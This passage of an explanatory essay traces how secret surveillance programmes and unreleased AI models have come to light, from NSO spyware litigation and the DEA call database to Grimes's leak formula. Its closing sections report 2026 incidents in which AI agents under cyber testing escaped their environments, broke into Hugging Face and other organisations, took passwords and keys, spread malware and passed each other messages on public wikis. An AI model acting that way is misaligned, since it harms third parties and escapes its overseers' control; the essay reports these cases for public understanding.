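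Researchers usually have to work out which government is responsible by considering who would want to spy on the targets. CyberScoop reported that when researchers found Pegasus on 36 devices belonging to Al Jazeera journalists in 2020, they attributed the attacks to Saudi Arabia and the UAE with only "medium confidence". Better evidence can come from the government itself. In June 2025, the Italian parliament's intelligence oversight committee reported that Italian agencies had used Graphite, with legal authorisation, against two activists from a migrant rescue group. It found no evidence that they had used it against Francesco Cancellato, the editor of Fanpage.it.

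WhatsApp had warned Cancellato in January, but Citizen Lab's analysis of his Android phone did not confirm an infection, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *European Journalists Targeted by Paragon Spyware, Citizen Lab Confirms*. A negative result like this is weak evidence that a phone was not infected, because the attack may have failed or may have succeeded without leaving a lasting trace. The leaked Pegasus manual described a self-destruct mechanism and prioritized avoiding exposure over keeping the spyware running.

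### What WhatsApp's lawsuit revealed

WhatsApp sued NSO in California on 29 October 2019. Discovery gave it internal documents and staff testimony that outside researchers had never had.

NSO had said it did not know whom its customers were targeting. In court filings, WhatsApp argued that the customers' role was "minimal", because they only had to enter a phone number and "press Install", according to The Record. In the internal documents, the work is divided more evenly. Customers chose the targets and stored the stolen data on their own premises, while NSO built the attacks, ran the delivery servers and monitored customers' systems for security alerts. According to one manual, NSO's support staff could not see the data customers collected. NSO was more involved than a company that only sells software, but the documents do not prove that it knew each target's identity.

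The case also revealed the locations of 1,223 victims and the names of three customers: Mexico, Saudi Arabia and Uzbekistan. TechCrunch reported that NSO had cut off ten government customers for abusing Pegasus. Another filing, quoted by CyberScoop, showed that NSO kept using WhatsApp to install spyware until at least May 2020, months after WhatsApp sued.

The documents also helped authenticate an earlier leak. In 2021 a group of news organisations, with Amnesty International as technical partner, published the Pegasus Project, based on a leaked list of phone numbers that NSO's customers had supposedly selected as targets. NSO denied that the list was connected to its technology. Amnesty has now found an NSO sales representative's number on the list, with an entry dated 9 May 2019. That day, the representative sent colleagues a screenshot of a failed test infection of the phone. Chance is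 a poor explanation for a match in both number and date, though Amnesty has an interest in vindicating its own project. The match shows that the list recorded real activity on NSO's systems, but a number's presence on it does not prove that the phone was infected.

NSO did not hand over everything the court demanded. In February 2024 Judge Phyllis Hamilton ordered it to provide information showing everything the relevant spyware could do, and later clarified that this included the source code. NSO produced the code from only one server, and only Israeli citizens in Israel could view it. Rueckert and Pfennig's *Israel Maneuvered to Prevent Disclosure of State Secrets* reports that the Israeli government had also seized documents from NSO's offices and forbidden anyone to publish that it had done so.

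NSO disputed that it had deliberately aimed its attacks at WhatsApp's servers in California, and the missing code might have settled the question. As a penalty, Hamilton treated the deliberate targeting as established in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Motions for Summary Judgment* (2024). The same ruling held NSO liable for the hacking. A court can hold a refusal to disclose against the party that refuses, an advantage over a laboratory that has only an infected phone to examine.

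### The verdict, the injunction and the failed contempt motion

In May 2025 a jury awarded WhatsApp $444,719 in compensation and $167.3 million in punitive damages. That October, Judge Hamilton cut the punitive award to about $4 million and permanently barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp or its users. NSO appealed, and MLex (2025) reported that in December she refused to suspend the ban during the appeal. Both sides were still filing arguments in mid-2026, according to the Knight Institute's *WhatsApp v. NSO Group* (2026).

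On 8 June 2026 WhatsApp's owner, Meta, said it had disrupted new attempts to trick users into opening malicious links, and asked Judge Hamilton to hold NSO in contempt (The Straits Times' *Meta takes legal action against Israeli spyware firm NSO* (2026)). It relied on a statement by Meta investigator Andrew Blaich, who had found 23 new WhatsApp accounts. Blaich said their registration patterns, devices and connections to known servers matched earlier NSO testing, but did not give the details. NSO replied that WhatsApp had not adequately linked the activity to it. WhatsApp responded that NSO had deliberately hidden the link and was now using the uncertainty as a defence, according to MLex's *WhatsApp files reply in support of contempt order against NSO in US* (2026).

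Hamilton denied the motion on 16 October 2026 because WhatsApp had not proved a violation by "clear and convincing evidence". WhatsApp had taken a "calculated risk" by limiting the detail it provided. Rijo (2026) points out in *WhatsApp loses contempt bid against NSO over 23 alleged spyware accounts* that Hamilton did not find that NSO had obeyed the ban.

WhatsApp feared that revealing its methods would teach spyware companies how to avoid them. Apple had dropped its own lawsuit against NSO in 2024 for a similar reason. In *Judge denies WhatsApp’s bid to hold spyware maker in contempt* (Smalley, 2026), Natalia Krapiva of Access Now, a digital-rights group, said that requiring such disclosures would lead to "complete impunity for the spyware industry". Her concern is reasonable, but a judge who cannot examine how an investigator reached a conclusion has little basis for punishing anyone,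 so evidence that is good enough to warn a user may be too secret to use in court. The Baltimore prosecutors who withdrew evidence so that a detective would not have to explain his cell-site simulator had faced much the same choice between revealing a method and giving up evidence.

### US agencies as buyers

American agencies have also bought these tools, but the public learned of the purchases through reporters and records. In January 2022 *The New York Times Magazine* revealed that the FBI had bought a licence for Pegasus and tested it at a site in New Jersey. NSO barred most customers from attacking American phones, which Amnesty describes as a policy, not a technical limit. NSO had also shown the FBI a version called Phantom that could attack American phones.

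The FBI confirmed the purchase but said it had only evaluated Pegasus and never used it in an investigation. But documents that the *Times* later obtained under the Freedom of Information Act showed that in late 2020 and early 2021, FBI officials had worked on plans to use the spyware in criminal cases and had drafted guidance for prosecutors on disclosing its use. The FBI abandoned the plans in July 2021.

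In April 2023 the *Times* reported that a contractor had bought another NSO tool, Landmark, which locates phones, on behalf of the US government. The contract dated from November 2021, days after the Commerce Department had put NSO on a trade blacklist. The White House said it knew nothing about the contract, and the FBI investigated who had been using the tool. That July the *Times* reported that the FBI itself had been using it. The bureau ended the contract and said the contractor had misled it.

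ICE signed a $2 million contract with Paragon in September 2024. The Biden administration paused it within weeks to check it against an order restricting the use of risky spyware, and the Trump administration lifted the pause in August 2025. CBS News' *Sen. Gary Peters wants ICE to explain why it bought spyware* (2026) reported that Peters, the senior Democrat on the Senate's homeland security committee, demanded an explanation for the purchase in July 2026. Shaw's *Sen Peters Demands Answers on ICE's $2 Million Graphite Purchase* (2026) reported that he also asked whether ICE had used Graphite, Paragon's spyware, inside the United States. A forensic examination might show this where the contract cannot, but only if someone who suspects an attack brings in a phone that still holds traces of it.

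### FBI aircraft in public flight data

Aircraft are easier to observe because many continuously broadcast their identity and position to avoid collisions. Volunteers with inexpensive receivers collect these signals and send them to websites such as Flightradar24. Anyone can then look up an aircraft's registered owner in a government database.

In May 2015, during protests in Baltimore over the death of Freddie Gray in police custody, residents noticed small planes circling overhead and traced them through flight-tracking sites. The Associated Press (AP) followed up and reported in June that it had linked at least 50 aircraft to the FBI through 13 front companies. Over about thirty days, it counted more than 100 flights in 11 states and the District of Columbia. The FBI asked the AP not to publish the companies' names, but the AP published them because they were already in public records.

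The FBI said the existence of its aircraft was no secret and that the front companies protected pilots and operations. It denied using the planes for mass surveillance but acknowledged that they sometimes carried cell-site simulators. Flight data can show that a plane circled a neighbourhood for three hours, but not what equipment was on board or whom the crew was watching.

BuzzFeed News extended the search in April 2016, using four months of Flightradar24 data to follow about 200 aircraft operated by the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security. Their flying time fell by more than 70 per cent at weekends and on federal holidays, so most flights were probably routine work rather than responses to emergencies.

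In 2017 BuzzFeed News used the same data to look for unidentified surveillance planes. It trained a random forest, a program that combines the predictions of many decision trees, on nearly 100 known federal planes and 500 others chosen at random. The program compared features such as how tightly the planes turned, how fast and high they flew, and how long their flights lasted. It then scored almost 20,000 other aircraft on how closely they resembled the known surveillance planes.

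The reporters checked the highest-scoring aircraft against registration papers and other records. They identified planes that the US Marshals Service had used to hunt drug traffickers in Mexico, and aircraft that a military contractor had flown over American cities. The program also flagged skydiving planes, which circle over a small area, so its scores helped reporters decide which planes to investigate but could not prove that a plane was spying. It would tend to miss aircraft that flew differently from those in its training set, and it could not score planes absent from the data. Planes may be absent because some tracking sites hide aircraft at the request of the aircraft's operators, or because crews on sensitive missions switch off their transmitters.

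### Measuring phone networks

A cell-site simulator also has to transmit. In *SeaGlass* (2017), researchers at the University of Washington tried to detect simulators across whole cities. They put sensors in 15 ride-share cars, nine in Seattle and six in Milwaukee, and recorded signals from phone masts for two months. They used these measurements to work out how each mast normally behaved, then looked for exceptions.

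Near a federal immigration office outside Seattle, one mast appeared to transmit on six different channels during the study, while about 96 per cent of masts used only one. Another unusual signal appeared briefly near the city's main airport. Both were consistent with a simulator, but the researchers could not confirm that either came from one, because phone companies also test, move and reconfigure real masts. The method could also easily miss a simulator. If police switched one on for twenty minutes, a vehicle carrying a sensor had to pass during that time to detect it.

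The US government had similar trouble. In 2018 the Department of Homeland Security told Senator Ron Wyden that a trial in Washington, DC, had detected activity consistent with simulators, but that it had not validated the signals or identified who was behind them.

EFF took a cheaper approach with Rayhunter, free software released in March 2025. It runs on a mobile hotspot that then cost about $20, and examines the control messages between the hotspot and the mast. It raises an alert if, for example, a mast switches the device to an old 2G network, which has weaker security, or requests its identifying number in suspicious circumstances. Real masts sometimes do these things too, and EFF has changed its tests to reduce false alarms. Rayhunter may miss a simulator that avoids the behaviour it checks for, or that operates on a network the hotspot does not use. Volunteers have taken Rayhunter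 to protests, and by September 2025 EFF had reported no good evidence of simulators at those in the United States. That makes constant use at protests less likely, but does not rule out occasional use.

### Tools that leave no outside trace

Outsiders had nothing to measure in some of the earlier cases. Hemisphere searches took place in AT&T's database, and Clearview compared faces on its own servers. Neither sent anything to the person under investigation, so even an expert examining that person's phone would have found no sign of the search.

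An AI model that writes code on its developer's computers is similarly hard to detect from outside. It may become visible if it acts on someone else's systems, as in the intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Its computers also use electricity and occupy buildings that satellites can photograph, but a data centre may look much the same from above whether it is serving customers or running an undisclosed model.

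## How long secrets last: records and a mathematical model

A tool that outsiders cannot detect may still become public if someone involved talks or a court demands an explanation, but this can take decades. The five secrets below lasted between five and about twenty-five years before the first credible public report. The last column gives only orders of magnitude, inferred from which organisations took part, because none of them has published a count.

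| Secret | Start | First credible report | Official confirmation | People who knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police cell-site simulators | Mid-1990s or earlier | 2011 | About 2011 in one case; national policy in 2015 | Thousands |
| NSA bulk phone records | 2001 | 2006 | 2013 | Hundreds to thousands |
| Hemisphere | 2007 | 2013 | 2013 | Hundreds to thousands |
| DEA call database | 1992–93 | 2013, in part | 2015 | Hundreds to thousands |
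| Crypto AG | 1970 | 1995 | 2020 | Hundreds, mostly in intelligence agencies |

These dates cannot show how long secrets usually last, because any secret that is still intact is missing from the list.

### The DEA's call database

Hemisphere used AT&T's records, but the DEA also had its own call database, which was older and stayed secret for longer. Attorney General William Barr approved the programme in January 1992, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General, and the DEA served its first subpoenas on phone companies the following year. It demanded records of every call a company carried from the United States to certain countries linked to the drug trade. A *USA Today* investigation, summarised in ABA Journal's *DEA tracked billions of international phone calls in 'blueprint' for NSA program*, found that the list began with one country and grew to as many as 116. The records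 were only metadata, like the phone records the NSA collected.

The law let the DEA subpoena records that were "relevant or material" to a drug investigation. Government lawyers knew it was doubtful that this covered the calls of millions of people whom nobody suspected. In 1999 the FBI's general counsel called the legal basis uncertain, and the DEA's acting head then ordered a memorandum to "act as a counter" to that view. In 2005 lawyers in the Justice Department's Criminal Division warned the DEA against a similar scheme, and one of them later compared himself to Cassandra, the prophet nobody believed. None of these objections reached the public.

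The DEA also avoided situations in which a judge might examine the programme. To protect "the security of the program", it did not ask courts to enforce subpoenas when phone companies refused to comply. It told agents to keep the results out of court papers, and its training materials said agents could not share the results with prosecutors. Only four members of Congress received briefings in 1996 and 1997, and no others did until 2007. The inspector general, who investigates the Justice Department, learned of the database only in the summer of 2013.

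Snowden's leaks led to the end of the programme but did not expose it. On 5 August 2013, two months after the first articles about the NSA's collection of phone records, the DEA suspended its own on the Justice Department's orders. As The Intercept (2015) later noted, Reuters described a related DEA system called DICE that month, which reportedly held phone and internet records. But the bulk collection itself remained secret.

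The DEA's database came to light through a case unrelated to drugs. Homeland Security investigators had received a tip about an Iranian who wanted to buy electrical equipment. A search for his phone number in the database led them to Shantia Hassanshahi, whom prosecutors charged with violating the US trade embargo against Iran. The government would not explain which database it had used. The judge assumed for the sake of argument that the search was illegal, but still allowed the evidence from Hassanshahi's laptop because its link to the search was too remote. The judge also ordered the government to describe the database.

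On 15 January 2015, seventeen months after the collection ended, the government filed a lightly redacted description of the program by a DEA official, Robert Patterson. A later ruling, *Human Rights Watch v. Drug Enforcement Agency, et al* (2015), identifies this filing as the first official acknowledgement of the program. The Justice Department said it had deleted the data, according to HeraldNet's *DEA acknowledges phone records program that ended in 2013*. In each subpoena, the DEA had assured phone companies that it would use the records only for drug enforcement, which is hard to reconcile with the Hassanshahi search.

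### Crypto AG

Crypto AG was a Swiss company that sold cipher machines, which scramble messages so that only the intended recipient can read them. More than 120 governments bought the machines, including Iran, India, Pakistan and several Latin American dictatorships. These governments trusted the company partly because Switzerland was neutral.

In 1970 the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, secretly bought the company for about $5.75 million, hiding their ownership behind a foundation in Liechtenstein. Its founder, Boris Hagelin, had already cooperated with American intelligence for years. The new owners had the company sell machines with deliberately weakened encryption to many customers. The encryption looked secure, but American and German codebreakers could break it. The BND left in the early 1990s, and the CIA kept the company until 2018.

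Only a few executives knew who owned the company, although some engineers became suspicious. In 1977 the company fired one of them after the NSA suddenly could no longer read Syrian messages. He had apparently fixed the weakness in Syria's machines while visiting Damascus.

In 1992 Iran arrested Hans Bühler, a Crypto salesman who knew nothing about the operation, and held him for nine months on suspicion of spying. After his release he began asking questions in public, and former colleagues told journalists about their own suspicions. *The Baltimore Sun* reported in December 1995 that the NSA had rigged the machines. Its evidence included a record of a 1975 design meeting that an NSA cryptographer had attended. The company denied everything. Several countries cancelled or suspended contracts during the affair, but Iran soon resumed buying.

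Proof came in February 2020, when *The Washington Post* and the German and Swiss broadcasters ZDF and SRF reported on internal CIA and BND histories of the operation. The CIA's history called it "the intelligence coup of the century". Neither agency commented officially, but that November a Swiss parliamentary inquiry confirmed the main facts and found that Switzerland's intelligence service had known about the operation since 1993.

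### From the first report to general belief

The *Sun* was right about Crypto AG twenty-four years before most people accepted it. Official confirmation that the NSA was collecting phone records came seven years after the first report. *USA Today* reported in May 2006 that the agency was collecting the call records of tens of millions of Americans, but two of the companies it named denied taking part, and the newspaper later said it could not confirm their involvement. Officials admitted to the programme only after Snowden leaked the Verizon order in 2013.

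The philosopher Kurtis Hagen describes similar delays in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (2022). In the Tuskegee study, the US Public Health Service observed Black men with syphilis in Alabama for forty years without properly treating them. Hagen recounts that a group of Black professionals, including employees of the service, wrote to two national newspapers about the study, with no result. Peter Buxtun, who worked for the service, also tried repeatedly to draw attention to the study before the press reported it in 1972.

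Hagen argues that Snowden succeeded where earlier NSA insiders had failed because he had proof. That is mostly right, but a document has to establish the disputed fact itself. Mark Klein's documents did not show what the NSA did with AT&T's traffic, so the agency could still avoid confirming anything.

### Grimes's model of leaks

Estimates of how long a secret will last usually draw on a formula by the physicist David Robert Grimes. He published it in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016) to test popular conspiracy theories, such as the claim that NASA faked the moon landings. He reasoned that if hundreds of thousands of people had been keeping a secret, one would probably have revealed it by now.

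Suppose that *N* people know a secret and that each has the same small chance, *p*, of revealing it in a given year, on purpose or by accident. The chance that the secret has come out after *t* years is then:

1 − exp(−*t* × (1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*))

The expression (1 − *p*)^*N* is the chance that nobody leaks during a year, so subtracting it from one gives the chance that at least one person does. Grimes treats that figure as the average number of exposures per year. He assumes exposures follow a Poisson process, in which events happen independently at a steady average rate. The exponential term is then the chance of no exposure in *t* years, and subtracting it from one gives the chance of at least one.

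In the original paper, Grimes also modelled secrets whose keepers gradually die, but he used a formula that is valid only when their number stays constant. Some of his curves therefore rose and then fell, as if an exposed secret could become secret again. A comment on the journal's website, nmrqip (2016), *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, compared this to dead patients coming back to life. Grimes thanked the commenter, whom the journal's editor identified as Jonathan Jones, and then published a corrected formula that adds up the changing risk over time in Grimes (2016), *Correction*. The version for a constant number of people was correct as a Poisson calculation and did not change.

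### Three exposed secrets

Grimes estimated *p* from three secrets that had come out. He assumed that each had at least a 50 per cent chance of being exposed by the time it was, then solved for *p* using the number of people involved and how long the secret had lasted.

| Secret | People | Years | Estimated yearly *p* per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA's PRISM programme | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 in a million |
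| Tuskegee syphilis study | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 in a million |
| Faulty forensic science at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 245 in a million |

The highest estimate of *p* is sixty times the lowest, and all three depend on rough headcounts. The PRISM headcount is the NSA's entire staff, and the Tuskegee headcount is the modern officer corps of the whole Public Health Service. Grimes deliberately chose large numbers to show that the moon-landing hoax theory failed even on assumptions that favoured it. Spreading one leak over more people gives a lower *p*, which makes secrets look safer.

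That is a reasonable way to argue against a hoax theory, but it makes the lowest *p* a poor guide to a small group who all know a secret. If only one NSA employee in a hundred had known about PRISM, the estimate would be a hundred times higher, at about 409 in a million, which is higher than even the FBI figure.

The durations can also be disputed. Grimes counted the Tuskegee deception from 1947, when doctors withheld penicillin although it was known to work. Hagen objects that the researchers had been deceiving the men since 1932. Using forty years instead of twenty-five reduces *p* to about 2.6 in a million, below the value Grimes presents as his most cautious. For the FBI, Grimes notes that counting from the laboratory's founding in 1932 would reduce *p* to about 21 in a million.

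### The sum for a secret AI project

Imagine that a company uses an unreleased AI model and that 500 employees know about it. With the highest *p*, the chance that none of them leaks in a year is (1 − 0.000245)^500, or about 0.885. The yearly rate of exposure is therefore 0.115. Over six months that becomes 0.058, and 1 − exp(−0.058) gives a 5.6 per cent chance that the secret comes out. The same calculation for other groups and periods gives these results:

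| People who know | Six months, lowest *p* | Six months, highest *p* | Five years, lowest *p* | Five years, highest *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.01% | 0.6% | 0.1% | 5.9% |
| 500 | 0.1% | 5.6% | 1.0% | 44% |
| 5,000 | 1.0% | 30% | 9.6% | 97% |

A secret kept by 5,000 people for five years is either fairly safe or almost certain to come out, depending on which scandal is used to estimate *p*. The general pattern, that more people and more time both raise the risk, is more believable than any of the numbers, but most readers would have guessed it without a formula.

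The results also weaken one of Grimes's best-known conclusions, that secrets shared by 1,000 or more people "quickly become untenable". With his lowest value of *p*, a group of 1,000 would take about 170 years to reach a 50 per cent chance of exposure. He gets his stricter limits on group size by calculating when the risk passes 5 per cent, and most of his hoax examples involve tens or hundreds of thousands of people.

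A less obvious fault appears in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021), which applies the formula by the week. For about 887,000 drug company employees, it gives a 95 per cent chance of exposure within 45 weeks. The yearly formula, with nearly the same annual *p*, takes about three years to reach the same chance. The result should not depend on the unit of time, but it does because the formula allows for at most one exposure per unit, however many people know the secret. In the yearly version, even a secret shared by everyone on Earth would have only a 39 per cent chance of coming out within six months.

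Using the simpler rate *N* × *p* removes the problem. This barely changes the results for small groups but raises the six-month figure for 5,000 people with the highest *p* from 30 to about 46 per cent.

### Objections and replies

The science writer Martin Robbins and the economist Richard Tol commented on the journal's website that three cases were too few to support any general value of *p*. Chris Bauch, the paper's editor, replied that three estimates were better than none and that Grimes had used the lowest. This is a fair defence of the paper's argument about enormous hoaxes, but it does not help predict what will happen to a project with 500 staff, where the answer depends on the choice of *p*.

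Hagen's main objection is that all three secrets came out, so the sample may make leaks look more common than they are. Grimes acknowledged this possibility but thought his generous headcounts more than made up for it. They might, but nobody can check, because secrets that never came out can't be counted.

Hagen goes too far, however, in treating Tuskegee as a simple disproof. He argues that since one large secret lasted forty years, others of similar size could too, whatever the mathematics. But at the lowest *p*, Grimes's formula already gives a secret kept by 6,700 people about a one in three chance of lasting that long.

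Another problem with the headcounts is that organisations can divide up what their staff know. The philosopher M Dentith, whose criticism Hagen discusses, points out that people can work on a secret project without understanding its purpose. Crypto AG's sales staff are one example. In 2021 Grimes replied that such divisions fail in medical science because independent researchers check one another's results. That may be true of a published vaccine trial, but they cannot check an AI model that never leaves the company, so his reply gives little reason to expect that an internal AI project would be exposed.

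The formula also treats each person's decision as independent, but people watch what happens to others, as Klein and Snowden did. One disclosure can encourage several more, and a prosecution or a strict NDA can silence a whole office.

Grimes left discovery by outsiders out of his model and said that including it would only make exposure more likely. Such discovery mattered a great deal in the cases above, where a judge's order revealed the DEA database and Rigmaiden found evidence of the cell-site simulator in his own case file. A company that never has to explain its internal AI model to a court would avoid that risk.

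Grimes also assumed that a single leak is enough to expose a secret. The histories of Crypto AG and the NSA's phone records contradict this. Hagen adds confessions about the assassinations of John F. Kennedy and Martin Luther King, but these are much weaker evidence, since people may have rejected them because they were false. In the confirmed cases, leaks were not generally believed until later, so the formula at best estimates when someone talks, and the secret may remain effective for years afterwards.

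### Why timing matters for AI models

Many secrets only have to be kept for a while. The philosopher David Coady, whom Hagen cites, notes that a conspiracy can achieve its aim before anyone exposes it. The DEA, for example, used its call database for two decades, and the public learned of it only after the agency had stopped using it.

AI companies replace their models much faster than that. GPT-4 was used internally for six months before its release, and Anthropic acknowledged a model stronger than Claude Mythos 5 four months after announcing Mythos Preview. Even the shortest delay in the five historical cases, about five years, would span many generations of models.

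A company's use of undisclosed models can last longer than any one model, so it has more time to leak. By Grimes's formula, if 500 people know, a five-year practice has a 1 to 44 per cent chance of being exposed, while a particular model has no more than a 5.6 per cent chance of being exposed within six months. Company employees may be more willing to talk than NSA staff, who risk prison for leaking classified information, but nobody has measured their *p*. If someone reveals in 2031 that a company secretly relied on a dangerous model in 2026, regulators might still punish the company, but by then it would have used the model to build later ones.

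## How unreleased AI models have come to light so far

Most of the unreleased AI models that the public knows about came to light within weeks or months, much sooner than the surveillance programmes did. As with those programmes, nobody can count the ones that are still secret. Companies announced some of the known models, and outsiders learned of others through a badly configured data store and a break-in at another company.

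### The leaked draft about Claude Mythos

In March 2026, Anthropic left a draft announcement of its Claude Mythos model in a data store that anyone on the internet could search. Roy Paz of LayerX Security and Alexandre Pauwels of the University of Cambridge separately found the material. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*, reported on 26 March that the store held close to 3,000 unpublished files linked to Anthropic's blog. The blog's publishing software made uploaded files public unless a user changed a setting. Anthropic blamed "human error" and closed the store after hearing from the reporter.

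In the draft, Anthropic called Mythos its most powerful model so far and warned that it posed unprecedented cybersecurity risks. The company promptly confirmed that it had trained the model and was testing it with a small group of customers. By contrast, official confirmation of the Crypto AG operation came almost twenty-five years after the first credible report. Anthropic had little reason to deny anything, because the draft had headings and a publication date and was evidently part of a planned launch.

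The leak showed outsiders that the model existed and roughly what it could do, but not how Anthropic's staff were using it. Anthropic disclosed in April that they had been using an early version since 24 February, a month before the leak.

Later in April, a small group in a private online forum gained access to Mythos itself through a computer system that Anthropic reserved for its outside vendors, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to its advanced Mythos AI model*. Bloomberg had first reported the company's investigation. Mythos was no longer secret by then, but the episode shows that giving contractors access to a restricted model creates another way for the company to lose control of it.

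### Models that companies chose to announce

On 7 April Anthropic published a system card and a separate risk assessment for the model, which it now called Claude Mythos Preview. It had never published a system card for a model it was not making generally available. According to the card, early signs of the model's strength worried the company enough that, for the first time, it held a 24-hour safety review before letting staff use a model widely. The review was meant to check that the model would not damage Anthropic's own systems.

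In the risk assessment, Anthropic described its heavy internal use of the model and admitted to errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It did not think these errors posed significant risks with a model at this level, but it had found some of them only after staff began using the model. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic also revealed that its staff reported being four times as productive on average with Mythos Preview.

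This is far more than any police force volunteered about its cell-site simulators, and some of it is unflattering. But the company published it six weeks after staff began using the model. Anthropic's last general risk report before then had covered nothing more capable than Claude Opus 4.6, the previous model. Anthropic decided what to disclose and when, and outsiders could check little of it.

Companies also reveal unreleased models by announcing their achievements. In July 2025 OpenAI said that, in a test it ran itself, an experimental model had solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal score. The company did not plan to release a model of that strength for several months. Mathematicians could check the proofs, so this claim was easier to verify than most claims about internal models. But a proof shows only what a model can do, not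 what the company's staff use it for.

OpenAI has also disclosed some of that work. Charnock and colleagues quote the company's statement that researchers used Codex, its coding agent, to monitor and debug the training of new versions of Codex.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack computer systems when the AI agents escaped their closed environment and broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face announced the intrusion before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. The dates below come mainly from the technical report OpenAI published in August.

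| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents leaving one another messages and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security alert leads OpenAI staff to a hacking test, which they allow to continue |
| 5 July | After another alert, OpenAI finds that agents have taken control of an internal server, and shuts it down |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
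| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| 17 July | OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asks whether the intrusion affected its data |
| 19 July | OpenAI receives a new alert but sees no connection with Hugging Face |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds Hugging Face passwords and keys among its agents' files, and the two companies compare evidence |
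| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its own models were responsible |
| 28 July | OpenAI explains that one of them was an internal prototype never meant for release |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company reconstructed an intrusion from more than 17,000 recorded events. The company could tell that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack, but not which model powered it. It thought the attacker might have been using a commercial model with its restrictions disabled, or one that anyone could download. Spyware researchers have a similar problem when they can recognise an attack on a phone but can't identify the government behind it.

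Hugging Face might eventually have traced the attack to OpenAI without help. It had hired forensic specialists and told law enforcement, and by 20 July its investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI deserves some credit for naming itself within a day of finding the link, although it would have struggled to keep the link secret once Hugging Face had matching evidence.

The first admission was also misleading in one respect. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) wrote that the models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol, already available to customers, and "an even more capable pre-release model". The public then had only three documents to go on, which Willison (2026) lists in *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*: a research paper about the hacking test, Hugging Face's post and OpenAI's statement. Readers could reasonably have taken "pre-release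 model" to mean a forthcoming product, an impression OpenAI corrected a week later. In its August report, OpenAI added that the prototype was about the same size as GPT-5.6 Sol and that only a small number of staff had used it, for internal research.

The August report also revealed another internal model that OpenAI did not intend to release. It belonged to the same family as Astra, the company's next product, and had been involved in the activity that set off the alert on 19 July. The activity was inside OpenAI's systems, so no outsider would have noticed it.

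OpenAI conceded that it could have responded faster to some early signals. It said that in early July, the leaders responsible for handling incidents had not understood that the agents were communicating with one another, or why that mattered.

The intrusion exposed models in a laboratory test, not an undisclosed deployment. But the test affected another company, and the public learned from it that OpenAI had a powerful model it never planned to sell.

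### What Anthropic found in its old records

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to look for similar incidents. On 23 July it began reviewing 141,006 of its test runs in which a model might have reached the internet. By the next day it had found three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems. It notified the organisations on 27 July and published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July.

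The earliest of these incidents happened in April. Anthropic believed the tests had no internet connection and had told the models so, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside firm that ran the test environment, had left a connection open. In the most serious case, a model obtained passwords and keys and reached a database containing several hundred rows of a real company's data. The models involved were Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model.

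Anthropic first reached two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything. In another incident, a model uploaded malicious software to a public code library. The library's automatic security checks removed it after about an hour, but 15 real computers had already run it. The checks limited the damage but did not lead anyone to Anthropic.

The company had held the evidence for months without examining it closely. *The AI Agent Security Review That Had to Grow 3,400 Times* (Goryachev, 2026) reports that a later scan of roughly 481 million transcripts found a fourth incident, from January 2026, that the first review had missed. It involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic did not release until February. Goryachev's account appeared in September, about eight months after the incident.

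Other cases followed quickly. Models being tested by the UK government's AI Security Institute took 19 actions to try to hack third parties, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). OpenAI also acknowledged an incident at Irregular much like Anthropic's, and its spokesperson said the tests used reduced safeguards and did not reflect ordinary use. Agents at Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot AI had also escaped their test environments, according to Axios' *AI agents have a history of escaping tests* (2026). Security experts told Axios they were surprised that AI companies had lacked the controls to notice such escapes as they happened.

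### Messages on a German wiki

Independent researchers found another case by searching the public web. In late August 2026, a group that included Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety organisation Nightingale, and Cormac Slade Byrd, a former quantitative trader, looked for signs of unauthorised activity by AI agents. Reuters reported on 4 September that they had found more than 15,000 edits by agents on DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers. The agents appeared to come from OpenAI and had used the site to leave one another messages.

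Agents began posting collections of links there on 24 May, according to a timeline published by Willison. The activity lasted about two months, and the researchers were the first to notice it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say*. The site was nearly dormant, so it had few regular users to complain. But the edits remained public, and the researchers could publish their data for others to examine. The volunteers who traced FBI aircraft through public flight data had a similar advantage.

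Others soon found more activity, including on a chemistry wiki built by a high-school teacher and on simple text-sharing sites, according to *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026). The software developer Kenneth DeGraff found that agents had used other people's access keys to get public crime statistics from an FBI site. Some of their queries appeared in a usage log that Vanderbilt University published online. As of 10 September, volunteers were still finding new sites, according to *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (Axios, 2026).

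These traces are good evidence of what the agents did, but not of which model they ran on or whether OpenAI had released it. Researchers thought these agents were separate from those that attacked Hugging Face, partly because these had permission to use the web. Their activity was still unauthorised, since permission to read a website does not include permission to use it as a message board.

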